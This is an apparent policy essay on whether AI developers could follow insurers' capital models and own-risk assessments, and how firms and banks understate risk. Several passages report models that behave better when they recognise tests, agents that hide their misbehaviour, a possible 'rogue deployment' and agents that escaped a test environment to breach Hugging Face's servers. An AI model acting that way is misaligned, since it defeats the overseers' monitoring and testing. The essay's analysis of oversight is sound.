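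Profit and loss attribution would need a substitute, since harm to strangers mostly doesn't appear in a developer's accounts. The developer could keep a register of incidents and compare each year's harm with the categories in its risk model. For fraud or ransomware, it might be able to tell from its usage logs which attackers had used its systems, but not what people did with a model they had downloaded. With enough work, this could become a reasonable test for common harms, but an empty register would be very little evidence about catastrophes.

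Much of the validation is feasible but would take work. An independent team could rerun the calculation, change the key assumptions and carry out a reverse stress test. This last step looks especially useful, because the team would have to find the most probable way the developer's systems could cause a catastrophe. The team could again compare the results with experience only for common harms.

The developer's model would fail the statistical quality test as a whole. The part on cyberattacks might pass after some years, because police and security companies keep records of attacks. The parts on biological attacks and loss of control have too little historical data, and the developer has no empirical basis for estimating how likely several catastrophes are to happen together. Insurers use expert judgement to fill gaps in their data, but the developer would have to rely on it for almost the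 whole tail of the loss distribution.

The model would also fail the calibration test, and there is no clear way to make it pass. The $8 billion is right only if the combined annual probability of the catastrophes is below 0.5%, and the available evidence can't show whether it is. Comparing several developers' models would help less than comparing insurers' models did, because the developers would probably use the same benchmarks and consult many of the same experts. Their models could therefore agree and still be wrong.

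Britain's reform would not get the application approved, because to set an add-on the regulator would have to know roughly what a correct model's result would be, and the error would have to be small. Estimates of successful attacks by one type of ransomware gang can vary a hundredfold. A partial model looks more promising. The regulator could approve the part on cyberattacks once it was good enough and set a fixed amount for the rest. It would need such an amount anyway, in case it rejected the whole model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2024) tells insurers to have another method ready in case they don't get permission. Insurers can usually use the standard formula, but AI developers have no equivalent.

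Developers also release AI systems frequently, so if each new system counted as a major change to the risk model, a six-month review could end after the developer had replaced the system. The regulator could avoid this by approving the method that turns test scores into estimated losses and treating a new system's scores as new data. The developer would then need approval only when it changed the method, for instance because its systems had begun to solve every task in a benchmark.

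### Who could judge the model

The regulator would need the legal power to refuse a model, access to the developer's confidential information, and staff who understand both AI and extreme losses. No existing body clearly has all three.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers closest to those of an insurance regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, and impose fines. But the Act does not require developers to quantify extreme losses or have a risk model approved, so the AI Office would need a new mandate, and probably actuaries, to approve such models.

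The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. They would be well placed to check the test scores that go into a loss estimate. But their governments did not set them up to approve a company's capital calculations, and testing whether a model can find software flaws is very different from judging how often criminals will exploit those flaws.

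Private auditors could add capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, based on how much auditors can see and how little they must take on trust. It calls the first level the peak of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The risk of deception is a serious problem for a capital model, because a developer could save billions of dollars by hiding an unfavourable result. Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, limits on staff moving between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when key assumptions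 no longer hold, which would suit a risk model that depends on the latest test scores.

Most outside assessments of AI developers still rely on public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers share confidential information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Even a short delay in publication could matter if the developer releases a new model in the meantime.

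Closer access would help with several of the tests. Someone working inside a developer could see whether managers use the loss estimates and whether the validation team is independent, which are both hard to judge from published documents. However, an assessor working under a contract with the developer has no legal power to reject a risk model. EU insurance supervisors have that power but may not tell the public when they use it. A regulator for AI could place its own examiners inside developers, act on what they find and publish its decisions. It still could not verify the calibration of the tail, so it should not let a developer's own model determine how much capital the developer holds against catastrophes.

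## How firms understate risk and how regulators respond

An insurer that lowers its calculated capital requirement from €100 million to €90 million can pay the other €10 million to its shareholders or use it to sell more policies. Its supervisor has approved the model, but the insurer's staff work with it every day and know which assumptions matter most. They can lower the requirement without falsifying anything, by choosing assumptions they can defend. Suppose experts could reasonably set each of ten assumptions higher or lower, and each lower choice cuts the requirement by 3%. An insurer that always makes the lower choice reduces its requirement by 26%.

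The best evidence that firms understate risk comes from banks, because borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare the banks' estimates with actual defaults.

### What German banks reported

In 2007, the new international Basel II rules allowed German banks to set the capital for a loan using their own estimate of the borrower's probability of default over the next year. Only the largest banks did so. Supervisors had to approve each model, so these banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time. For some years, a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others.

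Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to compare estimates for the same company in the same year. If a company had borrowed from two of these banks, one loan might already fall under the new rules while the other was still awaiting approval to move to them. Both banks were estimating the same probability, but the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it affected capital, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. A recession or a bad year for one industry can't explain this gap, because both estimates concerned the same borrower.

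The lower estimates were also less accurate. In a 2016 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates under the new rules were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates, a large error given that the median estimate was 0.38%. They roughly calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Estimates for loans still awaiting approval did not have the same downward bias.

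Behn and colleagues found that banks underestimated risk more if they were short of capital or if loans made up most of their business. The error was also larger for borrowers with a low probability of default, for whom a small reduction in the estimate saves a lot of capital. Honest mistakes would not normally be largest where they save the most money, though they are possible, especially during a financial crisis. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than the estimates implied.

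When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimated probability of default did not change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have simply marked down their old estimates. But they underestimated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. One possible reason is that banks had less incentive to record unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. If so, a supervisor looking for a falsified figure might never find one. The approval process did not prevent the bias, even though supervisors had delayed each approval until they were comfortable with the model.

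### The more mixed evidence on insurers

Insurers also tend to need less capital under their own models. EIOPA (2024) studied how 75 insurers in 31 groups modelled the risk that non-life claims exceed premiums or reserves. Their capital requirements, relative to the size of their business, varied a lot and were generally lower than under the standard formula. Even insurers with similar distributions of profits and losses had notably different requirements.

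Many of the insurers with lower requirements relied on uncertain estimates of future profits. Suppose claims in a very bad year would exceed the expected amount by €40 million. An insurer that forecasts an ordinary profit of €10 million can subtract it and hold €30 million of capital. If it raises its forecast to €20 million, it needs to hold only €20 million, although its policies are just as risky. European supervisors are analysing this practice further. However, requirements did not fall relative to the size of the business over the first five years of Solvency II, which is some evidence that insurers were not gradually adjusting their models downwards.

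EIOPA (2026) compared models of market and credit risk from 22 participants, which hold almost all the euro investments of insurers with approved models for these risks. The models gave moderately to significantly different results for some assets. EIOPA attributes part of the variation to known features of the insurers' models and businesses. The rest probably reflects some errors, but the comparison doesn't show whether they lower or raise required capital.

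An insurer's own model can give a lower figure than the standard formula for innocent reasons. The formula has to suit thousands of insurers, and Grochola and Schlütter note that regulators built some safety buffers into it. Insurers with unusually safe business also gain most from paying for their own models, so a model built in good faith will often give a lower figure. Some insurers even include risks that the formula leaves out. The formula requires no capital for the risk that an EU government defaults on its bonds, but 16% of the insurers with internal models in Grochola and Schlütter's sample counted this risk in 2020.

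The same researchers found clearer signs of strategy in insurers' use of optional measures, most of which adjust the interest rate used to discount future payments. A payment of €100 million due in ten years counts as a liability of €82 million at 2% interest but only €78 million at 2.5%, so a higher rate makes an insurer look healthier. The measures raised the solvency ratio, which is own funds as a share of required capital, by an average of 29 percentage points. In 2018, one of them raised Legal & General's ratio from 25% to 189%. None of the annual ratios in the sample were below 100%, but up to 7.3% would have been without the measures.

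Two of the measures raised ratios more for insurers that were otherwise less solvent, and Grochola and Schlütter conclude that insurers use the measures to make their ratios look as good as possible and to hide risks. This may be too harsh, because lawmakers intended the measures partly for insurers that hold bonds for decades and can ignore short-term price changes. They therefore partly wanted insurers that are sensitive to interest rates to use the measures heavily. Insurers must also publish the effect of each measure, which is how the researchers could calculate it.

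The results for internal models are less suspicious, but they depend on the comparison. More solvent insurers tend to use internal models, even after allowing for size and several other differences, which counts against the idea that weak insurers use them to look strong. The simple averages for 2020 are less reassuring. Insurers with internal models reported solvency ratios 6 points higher than users of the standard formula, but 16 points lower once the researchers removed the most helpful discount-rate measure.

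The evidence that insurers understate risk is weaker than the evidence that banks do, partly because understatement by insurers is harder to detect. Behn and colleagues could check the banks' estimates against defaults every year, but nobody can check estimates of a one-in-200-year loss or an AI catastrophe that way. A lack of evidence that AI developers understate the risk would therefore be very weak evidence that they don't.

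### How regulators push back

Supervisors can identify outliers by requiring every firm to run the same test portfolio through its model. If four insurers calculate requirements between €95 million and €105 million and a fifth calculates €60 million, the supervisor knows to question the fifth. EIOPA's comparative studies serve a similar purpose. After the 2024 study, EIOPA notified the outliers, and pressure from supervisors has already led to changes in some models. But comparisons can't reveal an error that all the firms share. If the right figure is €150 million, the insurer that calculated €105 million looks the most cautious of the five. A firm that knows the portfolio in advance could also adjust its model to do well on it.

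Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (2025) monitors how a model's results change after approval. It defines model drift as the risk that modelled capital requirements reflect a firm's risks less well over time. It compares the modelled requirement with simpler quantities, such as premiums, expected claims and the standard formula's result. Insurers with a lot of non-life business must send it the standard formula's result privately every year, but they don't need an outside audit of the figure.

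Suppose an insurer's modelled requirement falls from 60% of its premiums to 45% over five years, while the standard formula's result stays at 70%. The regulator would want to know why. The insurer might have stopped insuring the most fragile buildings, which a simple formula may not distinguish from stronger ones, or it might have made its assumptions more optimistic. The regulator can use the comparison to decide where to investigate, but not to determine which explanation is right. The comparison also can't detect a model that has been consistently too optimistic from the start.

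Bank regulators have gone further and set a floor for modelled figures. In 2017, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, agreed that a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, could not be less than 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. If the standard method gives a capital requirement of €100 million and the bank's models give €60 million, the bank needs €72.5 million. EU insurers with approved models have no equivalent floor.

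A floor works even if the regulator doesn't understand the model, and once a bank has reached the floor, it gains nothing from further understatement. But a bank whose honest figure equalled the standard one could understate its requirement by 17.5%, the top of the range in the German study, and still be well above the floor. Once the floor applies, a bank also gains nothing by becoming safer in ways the standard method ignores. And a floor has the same gaps as the standard method. If insurers had a floor based on the EU's formula, it would require no capital for the risk that EU governments default.

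A capital add-on corrects an understated figure directly, but the regulator has to find the error first, and the firm knows more about it than the regulator does. An insurer that expected a €10 million add-on could also submit a figure €10 million lower to offset it. The regulator can avoid this by working out the right total itself, but then it no longer needs the insurer's model.

In a research brief on their findings, Behn and colleagues doubted that the extra complexity of the next set of bank rules would make the financial system more stable, and favoured simpler, more transparent rules. Their evidence supports this view for banks. The argument seems at least as strong for AI, because a regulator would have much less data to judge a complicated model with.

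### How a developer could lower its estimate

An AI developer that used a method like SaferAI's would have at least as many choices as an insurer. It would start by choosing scenarios. SaferAI's researchers kept only nine of their 560 possible scenarios. A developer could pick nine that cause little damage, and any scenario it left out would count as zero.

The developer would also choose the experts. Estimates from SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold, even though nobody was trying to skew them. A developer that knew experts' views in advance could get a low estimate by choosing those who think the risk is low, without influencing their answers.

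Developers can similarly understate risk through their choice of benchmarks. Most criminals need only a few of the skills that a hard set of hacking puzzles requires. If a model scores badly on the puzzles but writes very convincing fraudulent emails, a developer that uses only the puzzles will underestimate the risk of fraud.

A firm's least visible choice is how hard to test its model. A model usually solves more tasks if testers give it better tools, more time and several attempts. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had only a short time and simple tools to evaluate OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and expected higher scores with more effort. Those models are now old, but a low score for a newer model can still mean either that it lacks a capability or that testers didn't try hard enough to find it.

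The effects of these choices multiply. Suppose a developer's careful estimate would be $8 billion, but its choice of scenarios lowers the figure by 20%, its choice of experts by 30%, its choice of benchmarks by 25% and its limited testing by 30%. The developer would then report about $2.4 billion. As with the insurer's ten assumptions, a regulator might not be able to prove that any single choice was unreasonable.

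Developers have one reason to report high scores, which is to attract customers. A regulator could use this incentive by requiring a developer to base its risk estimate on the best score anyone has published for the model. This would work well for general coding ability, which developers like to advertise, but would do little for skills such as planning a biological attack, or for models a developer uses only internally.

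Outside testers can also apply the same methods to several companies, much as financial regulators do with test portfolios. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge. This conclusion concerns what was possible and gives no probability, but developers would find it harder to influence than an assessment whose methods they chose themselves.

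### Systems that behave differently under test

Even an honest developer with an excellent testing programme could underestimate the risk, because an AI model, unlike the storms and share prices that insurers assess, may detect a test and behave better than it would in real use.

Suppose a model breaks a restriction in one of every 1,000 real tasks. If it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see one violation in 10,000 tests. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be ten times too low. None of the regulators' usual countermeasures would help much either, because every developer's figures could be too low for the same reason.

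Researchers already knew that models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated, and recent evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond formal tests. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. It wants companies to treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security. That month it also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. If agents can hide what they do, a developer could record fewer incidents even as the risk grows.

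A developer can partly avoid the problem by studying real use instead of tests. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Real incidents are useful for testing monitors because the agents were not performing for an evaluator. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay. A regulator would learn more by replaying incidents that the monitors' designers had never seen.

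### The dismissals at OpenAI

A regulator is more likely to hear about selective testing or weak monitoring from a developer's employees than from its final report, which is unlikely to reveal either. But employees have to feel able to speak candidly to outsiders, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how difficult that can be.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy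 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct without giving specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. They also say that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that Wang had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to remove that access when it was no longer necessary, and, after opening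 a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes.

Later in the month, 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals. According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to that report, the executives answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

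The public evidence does not settle who is right about the dismissals. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control secrets, and a company that can't trust its staff with them will probably give outside evaluators less access. But even justified dismissals could make employees more cautious, because people who don't know what is allowed tend to avoid anything that might not be. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever side is right. A regulator that relied on developers' risk estimates would need something stronger, such as a legal right to question the staff who produced them, whether or not the company agrees.

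### What a floor for AI could be built on

Regulators need a simple benchmark, such as a standard formula, both to monitor model drift and to set a floor. For AI, the formula's inputs would have to be hard to manipulate and have some connection to the harm a developer could cause.

The computing power used to train a model is fairly easy to verify, and California already uses it to decide which developers its statute covers. But developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed charge would gradually cover more dangerous models. OpenAI's leaders have suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Revenue is easy to audit, but a developer could have a very dangerous internal model and little revenue. The number of hours that AI agents work measures how often something could go wrong, but it counts an hour of drafting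 emails the same as an hour with control of a power company's network.

Test results are more closely related to harm. A regulator could test each model itself, with the safeguards removed and on tasks it keeps secret, and then assign the model to one of three tiers. Suppose the tiers have standard figures of $200 million, $1 billion and $5 billion. If a developer estimated $1.5 billion for a model in the top tier, a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure would raise the estimate to about $3.6 billion.

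Nobody could show that $5 billion was a better figure than $10 billion, so the regulator would have to defend its choice as a judgement. The floor could still be useful because, even if the standard figure were wrong, it would limit how much a developer gains by understating its risk.

If testers had only a few days, or could not test a model without its safeguards, the regulator could also place the model one tier higher until they had finished testing. A developer that believed its model was safe would then have a reason to ask for more testing. Applying the same rule to any model that shows signs of recognising tests could backfire, because a developer might train the model to stop showing the signs. The model could then still recognise tests, and testers would have less evidence of it.

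In the German study, banks' estimates were less biased when they had no effect on capital, so a regulator that wants unbiased estimates of AI risk should probably avoid using them to set a developer's capital. It could set the capital with a simple rule and collect the estimates separately. Developers would still have some reason to understate the risk, since a high estimate could lead to stricter rules or bad publicity, and they might put less effort into an estimate that didn't affect their capital. But a regulator can require effort, for example by prescribing the scenarios and the minimum amount of testing, more easily than it can detect a bias spread across hundreds of reasonable assumptions.

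## The firm's written assessment of its own risks

Article 45 of the Solvency II directive, reproduced in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, requires every insurer to assess its risks and capital needs regularly and report the results to its supervisor. This Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement", so an insurer that reports a newly discovered risk in its ORSA doesn't automatically have to hold more capital. It therefore has less reason to understate the risk than the German banks had, though it still has some, because the supervisor can impose a capital add-on under a separate article.

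### What insurers have to write

An EU insurer has to work out how much capital it needs given its actual risks, its own risk limits and its strategy. It also has to check that it continuously meets the legal capital requirements, and judge how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR).

This last comparison includes risks that the capital formula omits, such as the default of an EU government. Suppose an insurer has own funds of €100 million, an SCR of €80 million and €300 million of one government's bonds. If it thinks a default could cost it 10% of the bonds' value, it might add €30 million to the SCR, ignoring diversification, and put its overall need at €110 million. It would then exceed the legal requirement by €20 million but fall €10 million short of its own assessment.

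The ORSA also covers a longer period than the SCR's one year. Article 45 requires insurers to consider both short-term and long-term risks, and to repeat the assessment without delay after any significant change in their risks. From 30 January 2027, EU insurers with material exposure to climate change must also analyse at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below two degrees Celsius and one with much more.

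American regulators adopted the ORSA after the 2008 financial crisis to see the risks of whole insurance groups as well as individual insurers. Their model law took effect on 1 January 2015, according to NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*. NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2022) exempts an insurer with annual premiums below $500 million if its group's premiums are below $1 billion. Other insurers file a confidential summary report, normally once a year. In it they describe how they manage risk, assess each major risk in normal and stressed conditions, and compare the capital they need with the capital they have.

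The manual lets insurers assess a risk in words if quantitative methods aren't well established, and gives some operational and reputational risks as examples. This makes the ORSA a better model for AI developers than the SCR in one respect, since a company can't leave out a risk just because it has no number for it.

### Stress tests and projections

The manual requires stress tests but does not prescribe a standard set, because American regulators think insurers' risks differ too much for one. Regulators can suggest how severe a test should be and which assumptions to use. In NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), Missouri's insurance department briefly explains how an insurer might construct its tests. If the insurer simulates its losses, it can use the average as the normal case and a high percentile, such as the 95% VaR, as the stressed case. If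 it doesn't, it can write perhaps ten scenarios for the next 12 months, from the most likely to a "very bad shock", and estimate how much capital it would lose in each.

Large international groups must also carry out reverse stress tests, which partly offset insurers' freedom to choose their own scenarios. An insurer can pick a mild storm for an ordinary stress test, but in a reverse stress test it must find a storm bad enough to ruin it.

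Insurers then project their capital over the period of their business plan. The 2022 manual suggests one to three years, and a more recent NAIC presentation gives three to five as typical. If an insurer has own funds of €100 million and a requirement of €80 million, its ratio is a comfortable 125%. But if growth raises the requirement by 15% a year, while profits add only €5 million a year to own funds, the ratio falls to 114%, 104% and then 95% over three years. A €15 million storm loss in the first year would push the ratio below 100% that year.

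An insurer whose projected capital falls short must say what it has done or will do about the shortfall, such as changing its plans or raising more capital. The ORSA can therefore reveal problems that the insurer's growth will cause, which an annual capital calculation might miss until they were expensive to fix.

### Who signs the report and what the regulator does with it

Under EIOPA's guidelines, an EU insurer's board should steer the assessment, challenge its results and approve them. American boards have a smaller formal role. The chief risk officer or another responsible executive, rather than the board, signs a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, the insurer applies the risk management process described in the report and has given the board or one of its committees a copy. The executive does not attest that the estimates are accurate.

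American regulators use the report mainly to decide how closely to examine an insurer, and when. They can request supporting documents, such as the company's investment and claims policies. Unlike EU supervisors, they don't approve the insurer's capital model in advance, but they can test it and ask the company to justify its choices. The insurer's own calculation of how much capital it needs is also separate from the capital levels at which regulators must intervene.

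### Whether the ORSA changes decisions

Article 45 makes the ORSA part of an insurer's business strategy and requires managers to take it into account in strategic decisions. It is harder to establish whether they do. The best recent evidence from the United States is a survey on the manual, which NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee August 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) reproduces. The survey closed in November 2025 with only 25 responses, from insurers, trade associations, regulators and NAIC staff.

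One respondent reported that health insurers' ORSA reports ranged from a few pages to more than 500, and that length often had little to do with the company's size or complexity. Regulators rarely let insurers remove material once they had included it, so the reports grew longer and more expensive while their value stayed about the same. Another respondent complained that regulators asked for detailed breakdowns that the company did not use to manage its risks.

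Some respondents, by contrast, thought insurers reported too little. Insurers' descriptions of their main risks ranged from full narratives to a phrase like "interest rate risk". Many companies omitted the required description of how they check their models, and some had stopped including the signed statement. One respondent wanted insurers to disclose whether they would keep paying dividends to shareholders under stress, since those payments could weaken a company already short of capital.

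These are opinions, and the insurers among the respondents had an interest in shorter reports. None of the responses shows that an ORSA led a company to drop a product or raise capital, but the survey was not designed to measure that. The survey does suggest that excessive detail, as well as neglect, can turn a report into a formality.

In July 2026, regulators also had to decide how much detail to require from insurers on the capital needed for each risk. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, argued that many companies plan for total capital, so dividing the total between risks would be artificial and add little. Regulators replied that they could judge a total much better if they knew which risks accounted for it. They changed some of the wording and adopted the requirement unanimously, but left insurers free to choose their own measure of capital. This compromise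 seems reasonable. AI regulators are likely to face the same objection to breaking down a total by risk.

### What AI developers write

The closest equivalent to an ORSA for AI is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models before release. It must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, in numbers or in words, so "unlikely" and "high impact" can be enough. It must also set criteria in advance for accepting a risk, usually as tiers of model capability, and estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than its current ones.

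New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to California's Senate Bill 53. But New York's law creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurers. New York has a member in the NAIC group that maintains the ORSA manual, so the new office could learn from colleagues who know how these assessments go wrong.

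Anthropic adopted a policy in February 2026 that commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, which are arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, covers who does the checking. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, it is unclear what the auditors will check, and an audit could confirm that a company followed its own procedures without testing whether its risk estimates are sound.

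The table compares the ORSA with the European code, the two state laws and a pilot risk report that Anthropic published in October 2025.

| | ORSA | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | Anthropic's pilot report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability estimates | Numbers where methods exist, otherwise words | Required, in numbers or words | Not required | In words |
| Severity | Usually as lost capital | Required, in numbers or words | No estimate required | No estimate of deaths or financial losses |
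| Stress tests | Required, mostly chosen by the insurer | Tests of capabilities and safeguards | None prescribed | Tests of the model's behaviour and abilities |
| Forward look | Usually one to five years | Estimated dates for reaching higher risk tiers | Regular updates, but no projection | Mainly models already in use |
| Board approval | Expected in the EU; US boards receive a copy | Board-level oversight | Not required | Review by a separate internal team |
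| Outside review | By the supervisor | By independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developers describe any they use | By METR |
| Publication | Confidential | Summaries where needed to manage risk | Frameworks and summaries of assessments | Published |
| Consequences | Closer supervision, but no automatic change in capital | No release if the risk fails the developer's own criteria; fines under the AI Act | Fines for breaking the rules | None automatic |

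AI developers publish more than insurers do, since the public never sees an ORSA. But insurers have to translate their risks into losses and project them over a business plan, which no AI regime in the table clearly requires.

### How an insurance regulator would read an AI risk report

Anthropic's pilot report assesses the risk that its models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might act against the company's intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". It argues that the model probably has no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument.

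An insurance regulator would probably welcome the outside review and the open discussion of weaknesses, but would want to know what "very low" means. If it means one in 1,000 for each model, a company that releases ten such models has a total risk of about 1%, compared with about 0.01% if it means one in 100,000. The regulator would learn more from even a wide range than from the phrase, because a range would show whether the risk becomes serious when repeated.

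The regulator would also look for an estimate of the harm. An insurer that identified a small chance of a major fraud would describe one or two cases and estimate the cost. Anthropic could similarly describe a model that tampers with safety research or steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and estimate the possible damage. These estimates would be rough, but they would show which scenario most needs guarding against.

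A reverse stress test would be even more useful. The case for safety rests on the model's goals, its abilities and the company's safeguards, and the regulator would ask which of these could fail together. For instance, a model with a hidden goal might also hide its abilities during tests, so being wrong about its goals could undermine two parts of the argument.

The report's narrow scope would be another gap. It covers sabotage by the model itself but not people using the model to commit crimes. That is sensible for a pilot, but an ORSA has to cover all of a company's material risks, and its readers need to see how they add up. Several separate reports that each found a low risk could mislead a regulator about the total.

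Finally, the regulator would ask about the business plan. Suppose a developer's AI agents work one billion hours this year and will work ten billion in two years' time. At the same rate of serious failures per hour, the developer should expect ten times as many failures. To prevent that increase, it would have to cut the rate to a tenth. Developers plan their data centres years ahead, so they could make such projections, although these would be less reliable for models with abilities that nobody has tested yet.

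### What critics found in the companies' frameworks

A risk report applies to particular models, whereas a company's framework sets out in advance how it will assess and limit risks. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that none provided for estimating probabilities or stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. (The institute published the essay as its authors' own view.)

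Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and then treat that list as the whole risk. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a company that understands a risk poorly should give a wide estimate rather than leave the risk out. They contrast the companies' approach with that of the oil industry, where investigators study accidents and near misses to find undocumented risks, so that managers can reduce or formally accept them.

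They also accuse the companies of treating test results as facts about what a model can do. In its framework, a company may promise safeguards for models that pose a severe risk, when it can only promise them for models it *believes* pose one. For example, if 5% of new models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects it four times out of five without false alarms, a model that passes still has about a 1% chance of having it. A company that treats every pass as proof of safety ignores that remaining risk.

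Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the risk it is willing to accept and how it reached these figures. They believe that building superintelligence would very likely cause human extinction, and they expect honest figures to make continued development look reckless. Readers can accept the point about tests without sharing that belief. The essay accepts that a figure may start as a guess, but it asks too much when it calls for well-calibrated estimates of unknown dangers, since nobody can check how accurate such estimates are.

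The companies have since revised their frameworks, but some of the same weaknesses remain. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-minus, followed by OpenAI with a C-plus and Google DeepMind with a C. Four of the nine had not published a framework.

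The reviewers found that thresholds for action were still rarely quantitative, and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group, and Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment decisions. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. Insurers' rules partly address this problem by requiring a named executive to sign the ORSA, though that executive may not be able to stop a risky decision either.

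The index also found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. A rule like Article 45 would require a developer to reassess its risks promptly once a new model significantly changed them, even before customers could use the model. Four months after this criticism, OpenAI described new reviews before staff use, which may address part of it.

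The companies have also weakened their plans for what to do if a risk becomes too high. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, but Collman and colleagues note that it later removed this commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. These plans fall seriously short of an ORSA, in which an insurer that lacks capital has to explain how it will fix the problem even if its competitors lack it too.

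These grades are judgements, and reviewers could weigh the evidence differently. The institute relied mainly on public information and companies' own answers, so a secretive company with good practices could score badly. The findings about missing thresholds and unclear authority are stronger evidence than the grades, because anyone can check them against the published frameworks.

### Why developers prefer qualitative judgement

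Developers have a reasonable case for describing risk in words rather than numbers. Meta wrote in its 2025 framework that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide definitive quantitative measures of a system's risk. Existing estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe support this view, since small changes in assumptions can change them enormously. A precise number could also make managers too confident, or encourage them to work on the risks that are easiest to measure.

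Insurance regulators accept a similar argument for some risks, as the ORSA manual shows. But they still expect the insurer to explain how it assessed the risk, what it assumed and how it controls the risk. A developer that can't give a probability for loss of control could at least say what evidence would make it more worried, and what it would do then.

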